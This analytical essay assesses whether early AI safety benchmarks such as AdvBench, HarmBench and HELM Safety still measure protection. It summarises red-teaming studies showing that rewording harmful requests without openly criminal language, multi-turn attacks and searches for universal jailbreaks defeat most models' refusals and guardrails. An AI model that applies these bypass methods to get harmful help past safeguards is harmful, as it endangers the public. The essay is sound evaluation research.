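### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The defence of old rankings draws on research into image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and by 2019 researchers had been competing on the same public test images for almost a decade. Many suspected that they had tuned their classifiers to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

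Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The classifier with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its error rate rose from about 17% to 28%. But the order hardly changed. The former leader came third, and AlexNet, a much older network, was 64th on both tests. A simple formula described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that was 10 points ahead on the old images was about 11 points ahead on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been tuning their later classifiers to the old images, that lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Accuracy on only the new images that the workers had approved most often was about 2 points higher than on the original test. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every classifier's accuracy on the new images by about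 the same amount.

Rankings may become less reliable as a test nears the end of its usefulness. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared classifiers' ImageNet scores with their scores on corrected labels. The two were closely related among the weaker classifiers but less so among the best. The paper described this as a sign that ImageNet might soon stop being useful.

### Hardt's argument and the evidence from language models

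The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks mainly produce rankings, and that rankings carry over to new data much better than absolute scores do. One of his examples is ImageNot, a set of messy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era networks on it, the networks ranked in the same order.

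Later studies of language models partly support this. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded the questions in six tests of knowledge and reasoning and gave them to 34 models. Most models scored lower on the reworded questions, but they ranked in nearly the same order as before, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every test.

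*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) followed Recht's approach more closely, using 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. People asked to pick the new problem out of five succeeded only 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. The leading models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones, but others lost up to 8 percentage points. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, so their old scores had overstated their ability.

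Hardt's essay also explains why language models are a harder case. The ImageNet competitors all trained on the same data, whereas language models learn from different and mostly unknown collections of web text, so a worse model might score higher because it has seen more material like the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same extra training for the task before testing it. That makes sense for comparing models' potential, but it would defeat the purpose of most safety tests, because a buyer needs to know how the model behaves as sold.

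### Attackers adapt, but photographs don't

Recht and colleagues described their experiment on image classifiers as a "benign environment", with nobody trying to fool the classifiers. Someone who wants a harmful answer from an AI model, however, can reword the request after a refusal, or try a new jailbreak once the developer has blocked the old one. A model trained against published attacks may therefore rank well on those attacks and still be just as easy to attack in a new way.

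Even a fixed set of attacks can change the ranking of models considerably. Kaiyom and colleagues published HarmBench scores for nine models, first on plain requests and then with GCG attack text added. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place to sixth, while GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. Of the 36 pairs of models, 29 (81%) stayed in the same order. Some of the changes could be chance, since four models scored between 0.60 and 0.63 under attack. Chance is less likely to explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than half its score while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about a tenth. An attacker who kept adjusting the prompts could change the order further.

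How a model ranks on one kind of safety also does little to predict how it ranks on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four tests of agents and found that the rankings agreed no more than random ones would. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the tests and the safest on a third. This counts against using HarmBench as a stand-in for overall safety, as Microsoft does. It doesn't contradict Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the same test instead of comparing different ones.

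Rankings are also of limited use to a company deciding whether to deploy a particular model, because the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous to use in a hospital. The company needs to know roughly how often the model will fail, and absolute scores changed most in the ImageNet experiment.

### Practical reasons for imperfect tests

Beyer and colleagues mostly criticise current safety evaluations, but they also set out the opposing case. Strong attacks take a lot of computing power, so larger datasets would shut out researchers who have little of it. A small dataset lets them try an idea quickly and is enough to show a large effect. One study used 50 prompts to show that attacks tailored to each model succeeded very often. Other researchers found that 100 well-chosen questions could closely predict a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 15,000.

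Another opposing argument, in defense of automated judges, is that language is too ambiguous for any set of rules to cover every harmful answer, so researchers can only keep improving the judges they have. Beyer and colleagues add that machine learning has often progressed despite flawed measures. Image generators, for example, improved rapidly even though their usual metrics sometimes disagreed with human perception.

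These are good reasons to accept small datasets and imperfect judges, but they aren't reasons to prefer old datasets to new ones. A hundred new prompts cost no more to run than a hundred old ones of the same length, and some early datasets aren't cheap. The RealToxicityPrompts test in Singapore's Moonshot bundle sends about 2,000 times as many prompts as SimpleSafetyTests. Even if flawed tests help researchers make progress, a buyer can't rely on them to show that a particular product is safe.

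### Which current uses the defence covers

The case for keeping the old tests is strong for testing tools. Someone who loads SimpleSafetyTests in PyRIT as a quick check before a harder test is using it as Vidgen and colleagues intended. The same case applies to developers who rerun old prompts after each update, and to anyone who keeps an old score next to a new one to show a long-term trend. Researchers can also reasonably use a small public dataset to show that a new attack has a large effect.

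The case for keeping the old tests doesn't apply to a vendor that presents a pass on plain AdvBench prompts as evidence that its product can withstand attacks. It applies only partly to the Future of Life Institute's use of the HELM Safety average, because the average can hide a failure on the easiest test.

Customers can reasonably use Microsoft's main ranking to rule out models that comply with many plain requests, but not to judge how well the others withstand attacks. Microsoft could solve much of this problem with the same prompts by marking the models that fall below a minimum standard and leaving the rest unranked.

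## Are the early datasets still informative?

Some of the early datasets are still informative, but only for certain purposes. HarmBench shows large differences between developers' models, whereas SimpleSafetyTests and AdvBench's plain prompts barely distinguish the best ones. A good score on AdvBench or HarmBench is weak evidence that a model is safe, because models that refuse these blunt requests usually comply when someone words them less bluntly.

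### A formula for saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index of how saturated a benchmark is. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, and asks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. The first step is to estimate each score's standard error, the typical size of its random error, where n is the number of test items:

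SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

The next step divides the gap by the combined standard error of the two scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

The last step turns R into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five models all have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, the index is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

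The index was applied to 60 text benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or programming. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them, and very high for 14 of those. TruthfulQA was the only early safety dataset among the 60, and its index was a moderate 0.55.

A benchmark's age alone was a poor predictor of saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. But in an analysis of several properties together, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

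### The index applied to HELM Safety

The Future of Life Institute collected these HELM Safety scores in November 2025. A higher score is safer.

| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | Anthropic's red-team data | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
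| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

SimpleSafetyTests has 100 items, so √n is 10. The best score, 1.00, has a standard error of zero under this formula. The fifth-best, 0.97, has a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / 10), or 0.054. R is therefore 0.03 / 0.054 = 0.56, and the index is exp(−0.31) = 0.73, which counts as high saturation.

HarmBench has 400 items, so √n is 20. The best score is 0.98 and the fifth-best is 0.47, a gap of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.116. R is therefore 4.4, and the index is exp(−19), which is practically zero. It would still be practically zero with the 321 prompts in HELM Safety's first version.

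HarmBench also accounts for most of the differences in the overall HELM Safety average. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 and Grok-4 averaged 0.84, and about four-fifths of that gap comes from HarmBench. Without it, all six models would average between 0.95 and 0.98.

These calculations have two limitations. The index is meant for the five best models overall, but the table has only one model from each developer. A developer's best models may well score alike, so the table probably makes the gaps at the top look wider than they are. The scores are also a year old, and several of these developers have released new models since.

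### How far to trust the index

The index depends heavily on an unusual choice in the first formula. Statisticians normally divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the researchers thought the usual formula would make the largest ones look less saturated than they are.

TruthfulQA's top five models were 6.7 percentage points apart. Dividing by √n gives that gap a standard error of 8.6 points, so it could easily be chance, whereas dividing by n gives about 1.6 points, which makes the gap clearly real. Switching from √n to n would also cut the index for SimpleSafetyTests from 0.73 to 0.05.

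Akhtar and colleagues tested this by dividing by n. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category of saturation, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated. SimpleSafetyTests is more saturated than HarmBench on these scores whichever formula is used.

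A significance test also supports the verdict for SimpleSafetyTests. If one model fails three of its 100 prompts and another fails none, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Why Stanford's catalogue marks HarmBench as saturated

The HarmBench page in AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* marks the benchmark as saturated, which seems to contradict an index of zero. The catalogue doesn't define "saturated", so the reason for the label has to be inferred.

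The most likely reason is that AIMS covers many more models. Its data come from a newer version of HELM Safety, 1.17.0, which includes 81. With so many models, including several from the same developers, the top five may have similar scores even if the rest vary widely. If the top five scores ranged from 0.98 down to 0.95, for example, the index for HarmBench would be 0.76.

The same effect appears in real scores from Golchin and Wetter, who sent ten models the 200 "standard" HarmBench prompts. The five safest models complied with between 0.5% and 5% of them, which gives an index of 0.58, but Grok 4 complied with 36% and Qwen2.5 7B with 21.5%. HarmBench clearly separated the weaker models, while the safest were fairly close together. Golchin and Wetter also used a different judge from HELM's, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

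The catalogue's other labels fit this explanation. AIMS's page for *MMLU*, a general knowledge test, marks it as not saturated, but the page's results come from 150 models on an old leaderboard. The label seems to describe how those models did, and results from newer models could change it.

AIMS has also checked how consistent the HarmBench results are. It fitted a Rasch model, a method from educational testing, to 32,400 results. The method gives each AI model a number θ for how reliably it behaves safely, and each prompt a number z for how hard it is to handle safely. The chance of a safe answer is then

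p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

AIMS fitted the numbers to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. When one safe and one unsafe answer from the remaining results were compared, the safe one had the higher predicted chance of being safe about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So HarmBench results are far from random. But some of this accuracy comes from differences between easy and hard prompts, so it doesn't show that HarmBench can rank the best models.

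Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid test is saturated, the near-perfect scores may mean that developers have solved the problem it measures. Whether that is true of the early safety datasets depends on what they contain.

### Repeated prompts in AdvBench

Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the dataset. Golchin and Wetter used a program to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured the similarity between lists, where 1 is a complete match. Over 45% of the prompts had a similarity of at least 0.95 with another prompt, and over 11% had a similarity of at least 0.99.

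At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's prompts had a close match, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample from GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with close matches for 16% of its prompts, but that was still more than the 3.5% in its GSM8k sample. The looser threshold may exaggerate the repetition, since two AdvBench prompts can share most of their wording and still be about different crimes.

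Repeated prompts make a perfect score less convincing because they are not independent tests. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it refuses all n prompts in a test of independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n.

With 520 independent prompts, the limit is about 0.6%, or one failure in 170 requests. With a hypothetical 150 distinct prompts, it would be 2%, or one in 50. Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of close matches at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 and would put the limit at 1.4%. Models don't always respond to near-duplicates in the same way, so even if 207 is the right number of groups, the true limit is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%.

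Repetition also gives some subjects too much weight. AdvBench has 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that failed only on those would have an attack success rate of 4.6%. A model that failed only on a subject with a single prompt would have a rate of 0.2%, even if that subject were just as dangerous.

Still, the difference between 0.6% and 2% would rarely change a buyer's decision. A bigger problem is that both limits apply only to requests like those in AdvBench.

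### Blunt wording

Golchin and Wetter argue that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on openly criminal language that real attackers would avoid. The prompts often mention stealing confidential information, for instance, or ask how to do something "without getting caught". The researchers reworded the prompts to remove this language while keeping the harmful purpose, and compared how ten models responded.

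| Dataset | Average attack success rate, original wording | Average attack success rate, overt wording removed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

No model did well on the reworded prompts. The lowest attack success rate on any of the three datasets was 70.5%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench. GPT-4o complied with 81% of the reworded AdvBench prompts, even though it had refused all 207 of the originals, a result that on its own would suggest a failure rate below 1.4%.

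The ranking changed too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied as the safest of the ten models on the original HarmBench prompts but were the two least safe on the reworded ones. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 21 stayed in the same order, 21 swapped places and three were tied on one of the two versions, so the original ranking did not help predict the new one. Many of the new scores were close together, so some of the swaps are probably due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o's 89% and the lowest score.

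This weakens the argument that old tests still rank models correctly even when the absolute scores are wrong. Models stayed in nearly the same order in the studies that reworded knowledge and reasoning questions, but here the rewording removed the feature that may have prompted the refusals.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

One reason to treat these numbers with caution is that Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and could benefit if customers lost confidence in free datasets. The results may still be right, but an independent replication would make them easier to trust.

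GPT-5.1 both reworded the prompts and judged the answers, so an error in interpreting a request's purpose could have affected both steps. The researchers compared its judgments with human ones, but a separate judge would have been a better safeguard.

The reworded requests may also differ from the originals in difficulty. A less explicit request can be vaguer, and a model may answer it with information that is less useful to a criminal. To guard against this, the researchers counted an answer to a reworded prompt only if the judge found it both unsafe and practical, whereas for the original prompts an unsafe answer was enough. But they still relied on GPT-5.1 to judge what would work in practice.

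As a control, researchers could reword the prompts just as extensively but keep the criminal language. If models still refused, removing that language would be the likely cause of the jump. If they complied, the cause might be the rewording in general.

Golchin and Wetter's claim that real attackers avoid blunt language is also uncertain, because they base it on earlier writing about attacks, not on a sample of real requests. Some people surely ask for harmful things directly, and AdvBench's original wording is a reasonable test of how a model would respond to them.

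Even if the true effect were half as large, passing the original prompts would be poor evidence of how a model responds to more carefully phrased requests. Seven of the ten models complied with less than 2.5% of the original AdvBench prompts, but all seven complied with most of the reworded ones. Working out how much a pass should reassure a buyer also requires knowing how often models that resist rewording pass the original test. The study provides no estimate of that rate because none of its ten models resisted rewording.

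### Whether models have seen the prompts before

Contamination could produce the same pattern, because AdvBench's prompts have been public since 2023 and models may have learnt to refuse those exact wordings. Direct evidence of this is thin. Akhtar and colleagues cite studies that found contamination in other benchmarks. Among these, Balloccu and colleagues found that about 4.7 million benchmark samples had reached GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of test questions suspiciously well. Neither study focused on safety prompts.

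Golchin and Wetter removed AdvBench's prompts from StrongREJECT before using it, which left 288 others. Their results offer a rough check on whether models have mainly memorised AdvBench. If they had, they should have refused its prompts more often than the StrongREJECT ones. But the nine models tested on both sets complied, on average, with 4.0% of the AdvBench prompts and 3.8% of the StrongREJECT prompts. This suggests that models have learnt to refuse blunt requests in general. It doesn't rule out contamination, because StrongREJECT has also been public since early 2024 and developers could have trained on both.

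Golchin and Wetter think developers' private safety tests and training probably rely on blunt language similar to AdvBench's. Their evidence is indirect. Developers had reported that the models they tested were reasonably safe, but the reworded prompts worked on all of them. If Golchin and Wetter are right, a model could pass its developer's private tests for the same reason it passes AdvBench, even if the developer had never seen an AdvBench prompt.

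A better test for contamination would copy the approach researchers used for school mathematics, by writing new prompts as blunt as AdvBench's on the same subjects and keeping them private until after the test. If models refused the old prompts much more often than the new ones, contamination would be the likely reason, whereas if they refused both equally often, it could not explain much of the high scores.

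### Problems that newer benchmarks share

The early datasets share some weaknesses with safety benchmarks in general. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% cover only known risks. A fixed list of harmful requests can test for known problems, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to include. AdvBench, for example, tests whether models will produce harmful text and instructions, so it can't show what a model would do if it could act on a user's computer.

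Another weakness is that 79% of the benchmarks use pass-fail scoring, which ignores how severe a failure is. A company that replaced AdvBench with a newer benchmark chosen at random would probably still have both problems. The review therefore gives little reason to single out the early datasets. The case against AdvBench rests more on its repetition, its blunt wording and the near-perfect scores models already had when it came out.

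### What each dataset can still show

SimpleSafetyTests can no longer rank the leading models, and new results are unlikely to change that. It is still useful as a minimum standard. Grok-4 scored 0.92, so even a leading developer's model can fall short of a perfect score. Researchers could also test whether SimpleSafetyTests scores predict how models respond to reworded prompts, as Vidgen and colleagues would expect.

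HarmBench is the most informative of the early datasets for comparing how different developers' models handle plain requests, but it may not separate the very best models. Anyone could settle this by calculating the index for the top five of the 81 models, since AIMS has released each model's answer to each prompt. It is also unclear whether a good HarmBench score means anything for less blunt requests. An independent team could find out by repeating the rewording experiment with prompts that people wrote and judged.

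AdvBench's plain prompts are weaker evidence than HarmBench's. The five safest models in Golchin and Wetter's study complied with less than 1% of the 207 distinct prompts, which gives an index of 0.87. Grok 4 complied with 18% and Llama 3.3 70B with 10%, so a buyer could use AdvBench to reject a model, but HarmBench does this at least as well with less repetition. New prompts in the same style would show whether contamination inflates AdvBench's scores.

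Anthropic's red-team data is harder to judge. The AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page marks it as saturated, but the six models in the HELM table give an index of about 0.27. Because the published scores are rounded, the exact index could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. The gap between first and fifth place is only 4 points, which errors by the automated judge could plausibly explain. People could settle this by checking the answers the judge marked as unsafe and a sample of the rest. HELM has also turned the recorded conversations into a fixed list of 995 prompts that it sends to every model.

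Leading models still score differently on TruthfulQA, but the differences may not reflect honesty, since scores correlate strongly with general ability. To test this, researchers could compare pairs of models with similar ability but different TruthfulQA scores. If the higher-scoring model in each pair also made fewer false statements to real users, the test would be measuring something useful beyond ability.

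ToxiGen suits Microsoft's test of whether models recognise hateful statements, and Microsoft could apply the saturation index to its own leaderboard to see whether the dataset still distinguishes between the best models. But a language model wrote the statements before 2023, so models that score well may not do as well on the hateful language people use now. Testing them on recent posts written by people would show whether they do.

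RealToxicityPrompts is the hardest of the early datasets to justify as a test of chatbots. It can still measure how a model without chat training continues web text, but few customers use such models. Someone would need to show that chatbots with more toxic continuations also give more toxic replies in ordinary conversations. Without that evidence, a company that runs the nearly 200,000 prompts in Singapore's Moonshot bundle would learn little about how its chatbot treats customers.

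## How much does an outdated test distort a security claim?

How much an outdated test distorts a security claim depends on how often weak systems pass it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a product is sound and a 50% chance that it is weak, meaning an attacker could easily defeat its safeguards. If 99% of sound products and 95% of weak ones pass a test, a pass should raise the buyer's confidence that the product is sound to only 51%. If 80% of sound products and 10% of weak ones pass, confidence should rise to 89%.

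The pass rate of sound products divided by the pass rate of weak ones is called the likelihood ratio. It is 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04 for the first test and 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 for the second. To update their belief, the buyer multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

Even odds become 1.04 to 1 after a pass on the first test, or 8 to 1 after a pass on the second. It would take about 50 passes on independent tests like the first to provide as much evidence as one pass on the second. The first test is still more useful for advertising because nearly every product passes it.

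A failure on either test should cut the buyer's confidence to 17% or 18%. But only 5% of weak products fail the first test, while 90% fail the second.

These pass rates are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would have to run the old test on many systems and then attack the same systems seriously. A few recent studies come close to doing this.

### Guardrails on public and new prompts

Guardrails are a good place to look for this distortion because companies often buy them separately and may choose them by their published scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, including JailbreakBench, which takes some of its prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. The other 145 were new. Each guardrail had to block the harmful prompts and let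 the harmless ones through.

| Guardrail | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The paper compares nine guardrails on public prompts and new ones, and all nine did worse on the new ones. The public scores also poorly predicted which guardrails would do better on new prompts. Of the 36 possible pairs of guardrails, 19 ranked in the same order on both sets, about as many as expected by chance.

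Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that let everything through would have scored about 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. The change in mix accounts for most of the fall in LlamaGuard-3-8B's score, since Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

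On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so the mix doesn't explain its result. A buyer who relied on its public score would have expected it to miss about one harmful prompt in ten, but it missed about two in three of the new ones.

The new prompts were also a different kind of test, because Young wrote them to sound like ordinary professional requests and expected that style to succeed. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. A real vendor might ask the same thing, so it isn't obvious that a guardrail should block the request.

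Young suggests that contamination may have inflated the public scores but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Some of its results suggest that wording matters at least as much. Taken together, the guardrails misjudged 9% to 28% of JailbreakBench's prompts, depending on the category. They were wrong more than half the time on two other public collections of jailbreaks, so being public evidently didn't make those prompts easy to catch.

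A small drop isn't enough to recommend a guardrail. IBM's older Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts, the smallest drop among the nine guardrails, but it started from 56%. In 11% of cases, it also began answering the prompt instead of classifying it.

### Attackers who adapt

Defences with near-perfect scores on static tests have later failed adaptive ones. A static score can therefore overstate protection even if the prompts are new to the system.

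Cisco measured something close to this gap by attacking 15 models, first with single messages and then over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe on single messages, with attack success rates of 2.2% and 2.7%. Over several turns, their rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points.

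The single-message score sometimes understated a model's safety. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better over a conversation than on single messages, a result that Cisco's commercial interest in finding weak models doesn't explain. A setting could also matter as much as the type of attack. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate of successful attacks over a conversation was 45 points lower with reasoning mode on. A buyer who uses a different setting from the tester may therefore get a much safer or much weaker system than the score suggests.

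### The price of defeating a model

A success rate doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effort in dollars for the leading models of four companies. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched the leaderboard in July 2026.

The team assembled 360 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks in five areas. It broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer. It tried each attack on a few requests first and ran only the promising attacks on the full set. It called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

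| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have looked equally safe to a buyer who sent only the plain requests. Each model answered one of the 360, even though the team asked every question ten times and counted a single harmful answer as a failure. Only GPT-5.6 Sol remained resistant under attack.

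Half of the requests made their harmful purpose obvious, much as AdvBench does, and all four models refused all 180 of them. In this small group of models, a perfect score on blunt requests has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help predict which models would withstand the attacks. The other half were technical requests that didn't state a motive, and all 15 of Grok 4.5's failures were on these.

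Even the new, expert-reviewed technical requests didn't separate GPT-5.6 Sol from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Replacing the old prompts with new ones would therefore not have solved the buyer's problem if the tester still sent them without any attack.

The dollar figures are less certain than the order. The average is the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the two models where the search found none, Timm and colleagues could give only a lower limit, so we can't tell from it which of the two is stronger. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about three in 1,000, and a search at that rate would cost about $14,000.

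A more careful estimate puts the price at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. It accounts for near-identical jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that one works reliably, but excludes biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The order stayed the same under every set of assumptions the team tried.

In a check of 600 answers, the automated judges also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified, but wrongly flagged only about 2% of the unsuccessful ones. The weak models may therefore be somewhat more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the table suggests.

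The attacks were static and did not change in response to the model's answers. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the team chose not to use the hardest possible test. The two models that withstood these attacks might still fail against an attacker who keeps adjusting.

### The same developers on HELM

The older tests put these four developers in a similar order. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded HELM Safety averages for earlier models from all four, along with their scores on AIR 2024, a test that takes its risk categories from government rules and company policies. The scores varied much more on AIR 2024 than on HELM Safety.

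| Developer | Models (HELM / FAR.AI) | HELM Safety average | AIR 2024 | Average cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 / GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.93 | Over $14,000 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 / Claude Fable 5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | Over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | $278 |
| xAI | Grok-4 / Grok 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.40 | $58 |

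The agreement is some evidence that plain-request scores can reflect how much work a developer puts into safeguards. But two of the 24 possible orders of four developers would have matched FAR.AI's result, so a random order had an 8% chance of matching. The model versions also differ, so the table compares developers at two different times.

The gaps between developers' scores are more misleading than their ranking. The HELM Safety averages for OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ by 0.07, which a buyer could easily dismiss. In FAR.AI's test of their later models, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed at least fiftyfold. HarmBench alone gave a better warning, but averaging it with the easier tests in HELM Safety diluted that warning.

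DeepSeek's models show how large the gap can be between refusing blunt requests and resisting jailbreaks. R1 did almost perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests but failed Cisco's jailbreaking test completely, although the two tests may have used different releases. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's May 2026 assessment of the later V4-Pro, reported that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for V4-Pro's predecessor still worked unchanged.

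A developer's position can change quickly. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own index, but its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later ranked Grok 4.7 third, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses private test items, still had OpenAI ahead of Google in November. It estimated that one attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. A buyer should therefore treat FAR.AI's prices as results for particular models in July and look for newer results before signing a contract.

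### From a score to harm in use

Even an accurate failure rate is only part of the risk, because some harmful requests are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with refusal rates from AIR 2024 and a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. They estimate how often a model would produce a given kind of harmful content as

frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

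The smaller Llama 3 model refused about 80% of requests for sexual content and 79% of those involving violence or extremism. But sexual content made up 5.9% of the real requests and violence or extremism only 0.8%, so the requests the model failed to refuse were an estimated 1.17% and 0.16% of the total. A company would see about seven times as much sexual content as violent or extremist content, despite the similar refusal rates.

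Models with similar overall scores can also differ in how often they would produce harmful content. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 84.7% of all the test requests and Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4%. Adding up the estimates for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, Sonnet would produce such content in response to 1.2% of real requests and Opus in response to 2.0%. The rate for Opus is about 70% higher, mainly because it refused fewer sexual requests. Differences between models with similar scores are smaller than the tenfold differences in the paper, which are between kinds of content.

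Frequency still leaves out how much damage each failure does. The paper's second example estimates the yearly cost of copyright claims against a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests. It multiplies these rounded figures:

- **Failure rate:** about 1 in 100, based on a HarmBench result for GPT-4 Turbo with jailbreaks
- **Share of requests that use a jailbreak:** about 1 in 100
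- **Chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit:** about 1 in 1,000
- **Requests per year:** about 3 million
- **Typical court award:** about $30,000

The estimated cost is roughly $10,000 a year. Using a very low or very high award would change it to about $100 or $1 million, while halving the failure rate would only halve it. The estimate uses a typical award, which is well below the average because a few awards are huge. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, so the expected cost is about 13 times this estimate.

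Yu and colleagues present these calculations as illustrations, and a company would need figures for its own users. But because the method multiplies by the failure rate, an outdated score that gets that rate wrong makes the risk estimate wrong by the same factor. Going by Golchin and Wetter's averages, for example, an estimate based on AdvBench's original prompts would be about 23 times too low for users who avoid openly criminal wording.

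### Whether buyers are misled

A score can overstate protection without misleading anyone. A buyer might ignore the score, test the product independently or add other safeguards. To show that an outdated test misled a buyer, someone would need evidence that the buyer saw the score, believed it meant more than it did, and made a worse decision because of it.

There is little direct evidence of how much outdated tests distort security claims. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create "a false sense of security", but they reviewed benchmarks and did not study buyers. Young, Cisco and FAR.AI ran experiments on how systems behave, but did not measure what customers believe about them.

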